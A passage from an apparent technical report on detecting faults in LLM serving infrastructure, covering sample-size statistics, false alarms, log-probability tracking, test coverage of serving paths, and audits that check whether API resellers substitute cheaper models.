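Even a healthy service scores slightly differently on each batch of prompts. The standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as the batch grows. The company raises an alarm when the score is more than z_α standard deviations below p. To catch the fault reliably, it needs a batch large enough for the fall to carry the typical score past that limit, with another z_β standard deviations to spare:

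δ = (z_α + z_β) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² × p(1 − p)/δ²

The value of z_α sets the false-alarm rate. At 1.645, a healthy service sets off the alarm 5% of the time. The test is one-sided, so only a fall in the score counts. The value of z_β sets the statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a fault of this size. A value of 0.84 gives 80% power. NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives its formula similarly, using a normal approximation.

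Assume that the healthy pass rate is 80% and that the fault lowers it by 20 points on the requests it affects. Anthropic has not said how much worse its misrouted answers were, so the 20 points are only an illustration. If the fault affects a share f of requests, δ is 0.20 × f:

| Where the prompts go | Share affected | δ | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed traffic, at the misrouting rate of early August 2025 | 0.8% | 0.0016 | About 386,000 |
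| Mixed traffic, at the rate of the worst hour on 31 August | 16% | 0.032 | About 965 |
| The bad path only | 100% | 0.20 | About 25 |

Because the formula squares δ, a fault that affects a tenth as many requests takes 100 times as many prompts to find. This explains how Anthropic could run evaluations regularly and still miss faults, and why supporters of continuous testing want to send test prompts to specific paths.

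The figure of 25 prompts is approximate. JMP, a statistics software maker, warns that the true false-alarm rate can differ significantly from the intended one in small samples. With 25 prompts, a company that raised an alarm at nine or more failures would have a false-alarm rate of 4.7% but would detect the fault only 73% of the time. The formula in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion* also accounts for the greater variation at a pass rate of 60%, and gives 29 prompts.

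The company also has to send the right prompts, since 25 long documents pinned to Anthropic's long-context pool might all have passed. All these figures assume the company already knows its healthy pass rate precisely. If it instead compares a batch from the live path with an equally large new batch from the reference, each batch has to be twice as large.

Tests need fewer prompts if the prompts are more predictable. If healthy servers pass 99% of the time, p(1 − p) falls from 0.16 to about 0.01, and the mixed-traffic test at 0.8% needs about 24,000 prompts instead of 386,000. But this calculation assumes that the fault still lowers the pass rate by 20 points on these easier prompts, and a model that has become slightly worse at hard problems may still answer easy ones perfectly.

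The cost of testing with 386,000 prompts depends on the kind of prompt. Chauvin and colleagues use GPT-4.1 prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 500-token question with a 200-token answer costs about 0.4 cents, so the whole test would cost about $1,500. If each prompt were a software repair, which the maker of the Claude Code tracker estimated at $2–3 per task, the test would cost between $770,000 and $1.2 million.

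Pinned tests make even the expensive tasks affordable for a single path, where 25 repairs would cost $50–75. Running them every hour on all 360 of the hypothetical company's paths would still cost at least $430,000 a day, compared with about $840 for short questions. The company's own computing costs should be lower than these list prices, but repairs would still cost far more than short questions. Outsiders have much smaller budgets. According to Chauvin and colleagues, DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

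### False alarms

Testing 360 paths every hour means running 8,640 tests a day. At a 5% false-alarm rate, those tests would produce about 432 false alarms a day, which would take 72 hours to investigate at ten minutes each. One real fault a month would be hidden among about 13,000 false alarms, and engineers would soon stop investigating alarms.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. To get about one false alarm a week from all 360 paths, the company needs a false-alarm rate of roughly one in 60,000 tests. It could send 120 prompts per test instead of 25 and raise an alarm only if at least 44 failed, when 24 failures would be normal. It would still catch a 20-point fall about 80% of the time. But this would raise the daily total from 216,000 prompts to more than a million. If the company kept to 25 prompts an hour on each path, it would need almost five hours to collect enough answers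 for one test.

Repeat testing costs less. When a path fails a test, the company immediately retests it with a fresh batch of prompts and alerts an engineer only after four failures in a row. Chance alone would cause 8,640 × 0.05⁴ = 0.054 false alerts a day, or about one every 18 days. The extra batches add only about 5% to the number of prompts, because healthy paths usually pass the first time. However, a faulty path has only a 0.8⁴ = 41% chance of failing all four batches, so detection would take an average of 2.4 hourly rounds.

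That delay is short for a constant fault, but an intermittent one could go undetected for much longer. With Anthropic's top-k bug, for instance, a second batch sent a minute later might have passed and cancelled the alert.

A sequential test keeps the earlier evidence instead of starting again. Chauvin and colleagues suggest exploring one such method, CUSUM, which dates from 1954. The company keeps a running total for each path. Every failed prompt adds to the total and every passed prompt subtracts from it, but the total never goes below zero. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the best weights are

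failure: ln(0.40/0.20) = +0.69

pass: ln(0.60/0.80) = −0.29

The total falls by an average of 0.09 per prompt on a healthy path, where it stays near zero, and rises by an average of 0.10 on a faulty one. An alarm threshold of 14.2 would keep false alarms across all 360 paths to about one a week at most. A faulty path would take about 136 prompts to reach that threshold, or between five and six hours at 25 prompts an hour.

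The weights suit a fall of 20 points. After a fall of 10 points, the total would rise by less than 0.01 per prompt, and the company might wait days for an alarm unless it kept a second total with different weights. A sequential test also helps little with mixed traffic, because each prompt provides almost no evidence about a fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

All these calculations treat false alarms as independent. But an error in the marking model could make hundreds of paths appear to fail at once, and they would appear to fail again when the company repeated the tests.

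### Log-probability tracking

Grading a whole answer as pass or fail yields little information. The log-probability tracking that Chauvin and colleagues published in December 2025 gets more information from a single token.

To compare an endpoint at two dates, they send it the letter "x" N times at each date. Each reply lists the most likely tokens, usually between five and 20 of them. If a token is missing from one of the lists, they give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher. They then combine the differences for all the tokens into one number:

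S = average over all tokens of | average log p at date 1 − average log p at date 2 |

They use a permutation test to judge whether S is too large to be noise. They pool all 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N, and recalculate S. They repeat this many times and count how often a random split gives an S at least as large as the original. If only three of 1,000 splits do, the p-value is 0.003, and noise is an unlikely explanation.

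They tested the method on TinyChange, their own benchmark of small changes to models. They made 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, 290 copies in all, by fine-tuning the model for between one and 512 steps, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a test on an altered copy gives a higher score than a test on the original, where guessing would give 0.5.

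| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparing the text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Log-probability tracking clearly costs less than algebra questions, but its overall advantage in accuracy is uncertain because the intervals for the two methods overlap. It was also much more sensitive to deleted weights. It reliably detected the loss of about 0.1% of them, while algebra questions did so only when about 6% were deleted, and the text comparison only when half were. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes very small changes.

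The choice of prompt hardly mattered. A 33-token prompt raised the AUC by only about one percentage point over the single letter.

The hypothetical company could send one such request an hour to all 360 paths for about $50 a year, or $0.14 for each path. In their study of live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues compared each 24 responses with the previous 24. With hourly requests, a change could therefore take up to a day to show fully. Sending a request to each path every minute would cost about $3,000 a year and fill each group of 24 in less than half an hour.

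The same study shows how strict the alarm has to be on real services. The researchers flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This rule produced the 37 suspected changes from more than 1.7 million responses. A 5% error rate at every hourly check would have produced around 85,000 alarms. The strict rule probably missed many small changes.

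A more important gap in TinyChange is that it changes only the model's weights, while most of the faults described earlier left the weights alone. A wrong kernel or lower precision should shift the probabilities much as random noise does, but a broken parser or a sampling bug would not change them. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that a company could shorten its answers by making the end marker more likely, without affecting the first token. Averaging dilutes rare faults here too. If 0.8% of requests go to a pool where a token's log probability differs by 0.5, the average moves by only 0.004, so the company still has to pin its requests.

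Outsiders are also limited by how few endpoints return log probabilities. Of 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, 710 answered a simple request, and 164 of those (23%) returned log probabilities. These included all the available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. This raises the cost of hourly sampling, but it is still less than $2 a year.

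### Every path or a chosen subset

Log-probability requests and short canary prompts use so little compute that they can be sent to every path. The argument over whether to test every path or only a subset is therefore about compute-heavy tests, such as software-repair tasks and long conversations. Moonshot AI's full set of checks, for example, takes up to 240 chip-hours, so running it once on each of 360 paths would take up to 86,400 chip-hours.

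Pairwise coverage is one way to choose a subset. The company selects configurations so that every pair of values appears together at least once, such as each model with each region and each chip type with each sales channel. The hypothetical company has 4 models, 3 chip types, 3 sales channels, 5 regions and 2 context pools, which make 113 such pairs. Each configuration covers only one of the 4 × 5 = 20 model-region pairs, so the company needs at least 20 configurations. A well-chosen set of 20 also covers all the other pairs. Running Moonshot's checks on these 20 would take 4,800 chip-hours.

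Evidence from ordinary software supports the approach. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) summarise ten projects in which pairwise tests found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as tests selected by hand, and 13% more defects in total. Pairwise tests work because a single value or a pair of values causes most failures. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, a single value caused roughly 40% of failures and a pair caused another 30%. Combinations of up to three values accounted for almost 90%.

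By those figures, pairwise coverage guarantees that tests reach about 70% of the faults, but a fault that needs three particular values can escape. Kuhn (2012) calls pairwise testing "not enough" for this reason, although no fault in that research needed more than six values. At the hypothetical company, a fault might occur only with one model on one chip type in one region. A set of 20 configurations can include only 20 of the 60 such combinations, so it has a one in three chance of including the faulty one. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 60 configurations, which is only a sixth of the total.

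These studies cover software that either works or fails on a given input. Nobody appears to have published similar figures for faults in serving stacks, where a company may need dozens of prompts to tell whether a configuration is working. Pairwise testing also covers only the factors a company lists. Anthropic's top-k bug depended on batch size, which a list of models, chips, channels, regions and pools would have left out.

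Weighting by traffic is a different approach, in which the company tests a path in proportion to the number of requests it handles. This finds the faults that affect the most requests, but it can leave a rarely used path almost untested, even if mistakes there are dangerous. The company can instead multiply each path's share of traffic by the harm a bad answer might do. Here is how it might divide 1,000 prompts an hour among three paths, with made-up weights for harm:

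| Main use of the path | Share of requests | Harm of a bad answer | Prompts, by traffic | Prompts, by traffic and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel bookings | 90% | 1 | 900 | 383 |
| Programming | 9% | 5 | 90 | 191 |
| Medical advice | 1% | 100 | 10 | 426 |

If tests were weighted by traffic alone, the medical path would take two and a half hours to receive 25 prompts. Weighting them by harm as well would cut that to under four minutes. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the company may not know what its customers use a path for.

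Supporters of testing every path can reply that faults often occur in paths nobody thought to check. In August 2025, a subset of paths chosen by traffic might well have left out both Anthropic's long-context pool and Opus 3, an older model. Supporters of testing only a subset can answer that many of the 360 paths run on the same servers, so testing each one fully would mostly repeat the same checks.

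The two positions are compatible if the company runs cheap tests more widely and more often than expensive ones. It can send log-probability requests and canary prompts to every path continuously, run the full regression suite on the 20 pairwise configurations after each change, and give extra graded tests to the paths that could do the most harm. If a cheap test fails on any path, the company can then run the expensive tests on that path.

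### Which tests would have caught the known faults

Suppose a company sends 25 short prompts an hour to each path, a log-probability request every minute, and 1,000 prompts an hour through its normal router. It also runs a daily regression suite and applies simple automatic checks to customers' answers without storing them. Here is how these tests might have done against the faults of 2025 and 2026:

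| Fault | How long it lasted | Most useful test | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misrouting | 30 days until the first fix | Routed prompts with path labels | Under an hour |
| Anthropic's corrupted output | Up to 8 days | Check for unexpected scripts | Hours |
| Anthropic's dropped tokens | 9 days or more | Obvious first words, on busy servers | About a day, with luck |
| Kimi K2's lost tool calls on vLLM | Not published | Tool-call prompts | An hour or two |
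| Azure's ignored effort setting | At least several days | One question at two effort levels | A day |
| Codex's weaker machines | Not published | Graded tests for each type of hardware | Days |
| Codex's language switching | Not published | Check for unexpected scripts | Hours |
| Codex's losses after repeated summaries | Not published | Long conversations | A day |
| Codex's command-line fault | 99 days until the report | Tests of the released program | Escapes tests of the serving stack |
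| Claude Code's lower effort | 34 days | Comparison of effort levels | Known before release |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 15 days | Session resumed after an hour | A day, on an affected build |
| Claude Code's length limit | 4 days | Wider coding evaluations | Before release, with the right tests |
| GLM-5's garbled answers | Weeks | Signals from the serving software | Minutes |

Path labels would have revealed the misrouting far sooner than scores. At 1,000 routed prompts an hour, the company would have needed about 16 days to send the 386,000 prompts required to detect a fall in the pass rate, which would have delayed the alarm until 21 August. With labels, 373 prompts, sent in less than half an hour, would have given it a 95% chance of seeing a misrouted request. The same chance would have required about 1,700 prompts on Bedrock, where misrouting peaked at 0.18%, and about 750,000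 on Vertex AI, where so few requests were misrouted that the fault hardly mattered.

Both language faults were easy to recognise from a single answer, such as an English one containing a Thai word. Codex's bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so a company would have to examine at least 1,200 sessions to be 95% sure of seeing one case. A check on customers' traffic could examine that many very quickly, but a check run only at deployment, like the one Anthropic added, could miss a rare case.

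The dropped tokens are harder to judge. After a similar bug in December 2024, a prompt with one obvious first word was a natural regression test. It would have caught the dropped tokens only if the server happened to be handling a batch of a size that triggered the bug.

Detecting a slight decline takes many graded answers. For example, if Codex's older machines lowered an 80% pass rate by two points, the company would need about 2,500 graded answers from each type of hardware to detect it. The company could easily afford that for a weekly test but not for an hourly one.

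Tests of the serving stack would have missed most of the product faults, because the servers were working correctly. For example, a test sent straight to the API would not have run the command-line program that contained the Codex fault.

A test that resumed a session could have caught the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning, but another change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the test might have passed there by accident. Monitoring cache misses might have been more reliable. Anthropic says the repeated deletions also caused cache misses, so a graph of misses in resumed sessions, broken down by software version, could have shown a jump soon after 26 March.

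Anthropic's tests before release left out the evaluation that later showed the drop caused by the length limit, so running more prompts would not have caught it. Detecting a three-point fall from 80% takes about 1,100 answers, which is not many for weeks of internal testing. The lower effort setting was a misjudgement, not a failure of detection.

GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had a fault that ordinary prompts would almost never have revealed. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users reported garbled and repetitive answers on complex programming tasks, but engineers could not reproduce them in a standard environment. After weeks of work, they reproduced the fault by simulating heavy load, which produced 3–5 bad answers per 10,000 requests. One main cause was that servers reused memory holding a conversation's intermediate results before earlier writes to it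 had finished. At a rate of four bad answers per 10,000, a pass-rate test on mixed traffic would need about 154 million prompts to detect the fault, if it lowered the pass rate on affected requests by 20 percentage points. A check for garbled text would need about 7,500, provided the servers were busy enough to trigger the fault.

Zhipu found a better signal in speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The model rejected most of the drafted tokens when the stored results were corrupt, and accepted nearly all of them when it was repeating itself. The company now stops an answer if the average accepted run falls below 1.4 tokens after the first 128, or if the acceptance rate rises above 96%. This check covers every request and needs no test prompts, but it finds only faults that change how many drafted tokens the model accepts.

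Reasoning length is another signal that a pass rate would miss, as a possible fault in GPT-5.5 shows. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) describes how a user examined 390,195 Codex responses in June 2026 and found 3,363 whose reasoning was exactly 516 tokens long. Another user ran one hard problem ten times. The four attempts that stopped at 516 tokens were all wrong, and the six that used 6,000–8,000 were all right. If length and correctness were unrelated, the chance that the four wrong answers would be the four short ones is 1 in 210. By July, OpenAI had not officially explained the pattern, which may have been a deliberate limit on reasoning, a bug or something else. A company that plotted its model's reasoning lengths every day would have seen the spike at 516 without having to grade any answers.

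These estimates all benefit from hindsight. A test for Thai characters is easy to design after they have appeared, and a company choosing its tests in July 2025 would have thought of fewer of these tests. But path labels, tool-call prompts and a comparison of effort levels, which were among the most effective tests, don't require anyone to predict a particular bug. Routine tests at a moderate cost would probably have shortened most of the serving faults, but they would have done much less for faults in the products built on top.

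### The missing data

To measure how many faults routine tests catch, a company could have one team plant realistic faults in copies of the serving stack that serve no customers, for example by changing a chat template, misrouting 1% of test traffic or dropping likely tokens at certain batch sizes. Another team would run the routine tests without knowing which copies were broken. If the tests caught 24 of 30 planted faults, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 92%. That interval is wide, but the result would be much better than the current evidence.

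Anthropic could also use old faults to evaluate its serving tests. It could run the tests on the broken builds of August 2025, as it ran its code reviewer on the Claude Code bug, and report how many prompts each test needed to detect the fault. The fairest tests to use would be new ones whose designers had not studied those faults.

Planted faults can't show how often real ones occur or whether tests find them before customers do. For that, companies would have to publish a log of every confirmed fault, with the date it began, the first alarm, the first complaint and the share of requests affected. They would also need to report the number of false alarms and the chip-hours used for testing. A year of these records from several companies would show whether alarms usually came before complaints, and how many false alarms and chip-hours there were for each early warning.

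## Whether outsiders can check what a company really serves

Published fault logs, path labels and self-tests are useful only if the company reports honestly, and some sellers have a strong reason to cheat. In September 2026, OpenRouter listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 15 cents (Fang, Feng et al., *KBF*, 2026). A reseller, which passes customers' requests to models that other companies run, could charge for the first model and use the second.

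*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists four common substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a quantised copy, a fine-tuned copy and a different model altogether. It notes that a host may make such a switch by accident.

The methods in this section need only an ordinary account, which the tester uses to send requests and read the replies. Recomputation and attestation could expose many substitutions, but they usually need the host's cooperation, and log-probability tracking works only where the endpoint returns log-probabilities.

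### Comparing two sets of answers

A correctly served model's answers vary, so the tester collects many answers from the endpoint and many from a trusted reference, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy the tester runs. For a closed model, the reference is the developer's official service, so these methods can check a reseller of Claude but not Anthropic itself.

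Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the difference between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If both sets come from the same source, an answer in one set should resemble the answers in the other set as much as it resembles the rest of its own. As a formula,

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are two answers from the reference, b and b′ are two from the endpoint, and k measures how similar two answers are.

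Suppose the tester asks for a choice between Oslo and Bergen many times, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference gives "Oslo" 60% of the time and the endpoint 20%. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two from the endpoint with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. So

MMD² = 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32

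If the endpoint also gave "Oslo" 60% of the time, all three probabilities would be 0.52 and MMD² would be 0.

Real samples always differ a little, so the tester uses a permutation test, as in log-probability tracking, to judge whether the difference is more than noise.

Long answers almost never match exactly, even when they come from the same model. Gao and colleagues therefore counted the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantised copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a company recognise its own text.

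In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. They flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of the model, since hosts commonly use either. They flagged eleven endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of the published weights as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

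Perplexity could still have been running the right weights at a lower temperature, which makes answers more uniform. The researchers printed three of its attempts to continue a passage about a book, and all three gave the same publisher and year, while the reference's attempts varied.

Together AI, which disclosed that it quantised models, passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, which is a reason for some caution, but the research team published its code and a million model answers, so others can check the method.

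### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Few customers send the same prompt ten times, so a dishonest host might notice the test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a method that sends each prompt once:

1. Take a prompt from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations and send it to the endpoint.
2. Run a trusted copy of the model on the same prompt 100 times.
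3. Score all 101 answers with the trusted copy. For each token, find its place in the copy's list of likely next tokens and take the logarithm of that place, then average over the answer. An answer made only of first choices scores 0.
4. Calculate r, the fraction of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. Repeat with 99 more prompts.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the reference answers, so the 100 values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model will often choose tokens that the trusted copy considers unlikely, which pushes r towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the values are. With n values sorted from lowest to highest,

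ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i))²

With four prompts, perfectly evenly spaced values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and ω² would be 0.02. Values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would give an ω² of 0.38. Four such values could arise by chance, which is why the method uses 100 prompts.

The rank test was usually better than MMD at detecting 4-bit copies, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit ones. Zhu and colleagues then tried both tests on live services. This table shows how often each test rejected the endpoint over repeated trials. The researchers treated a rejection rate above 50% as a real deviation.

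| Model | Where it ran | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | The researchers' own GPU, as a control | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% |

The tests gave sharply different results for Hugging Face. Its service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position and ruined the MMD comparison. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD figure fell to 21.1%.

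### When an honest host looks guilty

A missing space is harmless, but it might have led a careless tester to accuse Hugging Face of selling a fake model. Hidden system prompts are a more common problem. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the input-token counts that 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported with the counts that each model's official chat template should produce. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints, and some hosts had evidently added text that the tester never wrote.

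The researchers then took five small models and changed only the system prompt. The weights stayed the same, so every rejection was a false alarm about the model's identity:

| System prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 50 tokens on customer service | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
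| All | 67% | 53% | 7% |

False alarms matter a great deal when most hosts are honest. Suppose 100 hosts all add system prompts and five of them also substitute a cheaper model. With the rank test's 53% false-alarm rate, a tester would wrongly flag about 50 of the 95 honest hosts. With AgentProv's 7% rate, the tester would still wrongly flag about seven, more than the five that substituted a model.

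Such a flag is correct if the tester claims only that the endpoint behaves differently from the reference, and a customer may well want to know about a hidden system prompt. When Kimi K2 ran on vLLM, a missing marker ruined most tool calls even though the weights were unchanged. A test that flagged only a change of model could miss that kind of fault, so making a test fairer to hosts can make it less useful for finding broken inference paths.

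### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues looked for behaviour that would stay the same when the system prompt changed. Their method, KBF, short for "knowledge boundary as fingerprint", uses facts that a model only just knows, or only just gets wrong. Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones are inconsistent. KBF uses questions between these extremes, which one model answers the same way every time and others often answer differently. One of the questions is about the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane. The stored answer from GPT-5.4 is 126°C, and anything within three degrees counts as a match. The stored answer can be wrong, as long as the official service keeps giving it.

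The tester asks the official service to propose obscure facts, keeps the questions that it answers consistently under different settings, and then asks them all again to see how often it contradicts itself. If the suspect endpoint gives k mismatches in n valid answers, the tester calculates

P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and mismatch rate p₀

and flags the endpoint if this probability is below 5%. The rate p₀ is a cautious upper estimate of how often the official service contradicts itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that service contradicted itself on about three of 224 questions, or 1.3%, which gives a p₀ of about 4.4%. An endpoint of the same quality should therefore have no more than about ten mismatches on average. Fang and colleagues found one reseller with a mismatch rate of 13.4%, or about 30 questions, and flagged it. Another had 5.4%, about 12 questions,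 and passed.

In controlled tests on 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one, with no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. A September 2026 test of 28 endpoints, 13 of them for newer models, also produced no false alarms. Across six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents, KBF raised no false alarms in 30 checks, while Model Equality Testing raised 29. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

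Because of this tolerance, KBF flagged none of nine endpoints that served quantised copies, so it would be little use against a host that secretly moves from 16 bits to 4. The reference can also go out of date. When the researchers retested GLM-5 after about six months, its mismatch rate against its own old answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. A tester using the old answers could have blamed an honest reseller for a change the developer had made.

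### Choosing between equivalent tools

AgentProv uses a different habit, which is how a model chooses among tools that do the same job. The tester asks the model to schedule a team meeting and offers it several such tools with different names. Models have stable preferences among such tools, partly because of how their developers trained them. The tester presents 20 situations 50 times each, shuffles the order of the tools, and compares how often the endpoint and the reference choose each one. The comparison uses the same match-or-no-match calculation as the Oslo and Bergen example.

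AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and never rejected a model compared with itself. Model Equality Testing and the rank test also told every pair apart, so AgentProv's advantage is in avoiding false alarms. It still wrongly rejected two of six models when Wang and colleagues added the kind of instructions that agent software uses.

On nine live endpoints for open-weight models, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. AgentProv's verdicts look more plausible because five of those endpoints had extra input tokens that suggested a hidden prompt. But only the hosts know what the hosts were running, so the comparison can't show which test was right.

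Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used simpler questions, repeatedly asking models to pick a letter, number or colour. An audit took 250 requests, cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and detected most substitutions among 16 models. However, the test also rejected some models after a small change to their settings. The researchers concluded that such a test cannot by itself distinguish a substitute model from an added prompt, a search tool or another change in the serving stack.

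### A few substituted answers among many

A host that wants to avoid detection may use a cheaper model for only some answers. If it does this for one in ten, a batch of 200 answers will contain about 20 from the cheaper model. An honest host that uses an unusual temperature setting can change the batch's average more than those 20 answers do.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, observed that the two cases leave different traces. A new temperature makes every answer slightly more or less surprising, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers that are very surprising. They score each answer with a local copy of the claimed model:

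z = Σ (s(t) − H(t)) / √(Σ σ²(t))

The surprise s(t) is minus the log probability of token t. H(t) is the average surprise that the copy's own choices would produce at that point, and σ²(t) is the variance of that surprise. So z is how many standard deviations more surprising the answer is than the copy's own choices would be on average.

The tester next finds the temperature at which the z scores of the whole batch average roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of the host's settings. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for that count, the tester runs the local copy with 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, penalties and precisions, and a default system prompt. In one set of Qwen tests, the limit was five such answers in 200, so six would lead to a flag.

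The researchers checked 26 ordinary endpoints that they had reason to think honest, and wrongly flagged none of them in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. Here is how often 200 requests exposed partial substitution of Qwen3.8-27B when the answers were long and the host used its default settings:

| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
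| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third party | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

When Mei and colleagues set the limits for the older tests over the same range of honest settings, Model Equality Testing and the rank test detected essentially none of the 10% substitutions in the main trials. API-TAIL is clearly better at this task, but it almost never detected last year's model being sold as this year's (last row). This is a serious gap, because that substitution is an obvious way to save money.

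The audit's fairness also depends on its list of legitimate configurations. The model developer's own endpoint applies a presence penalty, which discourages tokens that the answer has already used. When the researchers left penalties off the list, they wrongly flagged that endpoint in 26.9% of audits. Even with the full list, they flagged another host in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although that host openly documents its own system prompt.

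None of these tests would help much with a fault like Anthropic's misrouting in early August 2025, which affected very few requests and still used the right model.

### What audits of resellers have found

Fang and colleagues used KBF on 28 endpoints from six resellers and flagged seven, six of which offered Claude models. In their wider survey, seven resellers offered Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed at five of them and the more expensive version at one. Resellers substituting cheaper models to save money would produce this pattern, but the cheaper version might also fail because it uses a different system prompt.

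In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 resellers and asked questions that the official models answer correctly but cheaper ones tend to miss. They flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price and two of the ten that didn't. With so few resellers, chance could explain the gap (p = 0.07).

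They repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model, and seven gained or lost a flag. A reseller that passes once may therefore fail two weeks later, either because its service has changed or because its score was near the limit.

The bills were easier to interpret. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. At $10 per million, 60,000 tokens would add 60 cents to a single request. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of the five, and that reseller had charged for the extra tokens. They couldn't tell whether it had added a very long hidden prompt or inflated the count, but a customer has reason to complain in either case and can do so without statistical tests.

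### Hosts that recognise a test

A dishonest reseller could answer any test it recognises with the genuine model and give everyone else a cheaper one, just as a host could send Moonshot's public prompts to its best servers. Testers' two main defences are to make their requests look ordinary and to keep changing them.

The rank test and API-TAIL use everyday prompts and send each one once. KBF's usual format, ten obscure facts in a numbered list, is more conspicuous, so Fang and colleagues also tried four other formats, including a single plain question per request. Each format detected all ten substitutions in a smaller trial, with no false alarms in five checks. Generating 3,696 fresh questions for six expensive models cost $7.07. Customers can also send the questions through a coding tool such as Claude Code, in the account they use for work, which makes it harder for a host to single out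 testers by their accounts.

Secret questions help against imitation too. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices in 48 test situations. It passed on those 48 but failed on 12 it hadn't seen.

These defences make cheating harder but do not rule it out. Fang and colleagues say KBF gives no guarantee against a host that recognises every question, and Zhu and colleagues did not test their defence against a host that knows exactly how it works.

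Partial substitution is harder to detect. In one AgentProv trial, a simulated host answered 60% of GPT-5.4 requests with the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini and still passed. Two rounds of KBF questions caught 95% of partial substitutions only when the host replaced at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. However, a host that replaces fewer answers also saves less. If a test reliably catches hosts that replace more than 10% of answers, a host that stays below that can cut its computing costs by at most 10%, which may not be worth the risk of losing customers.

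### A blind trial

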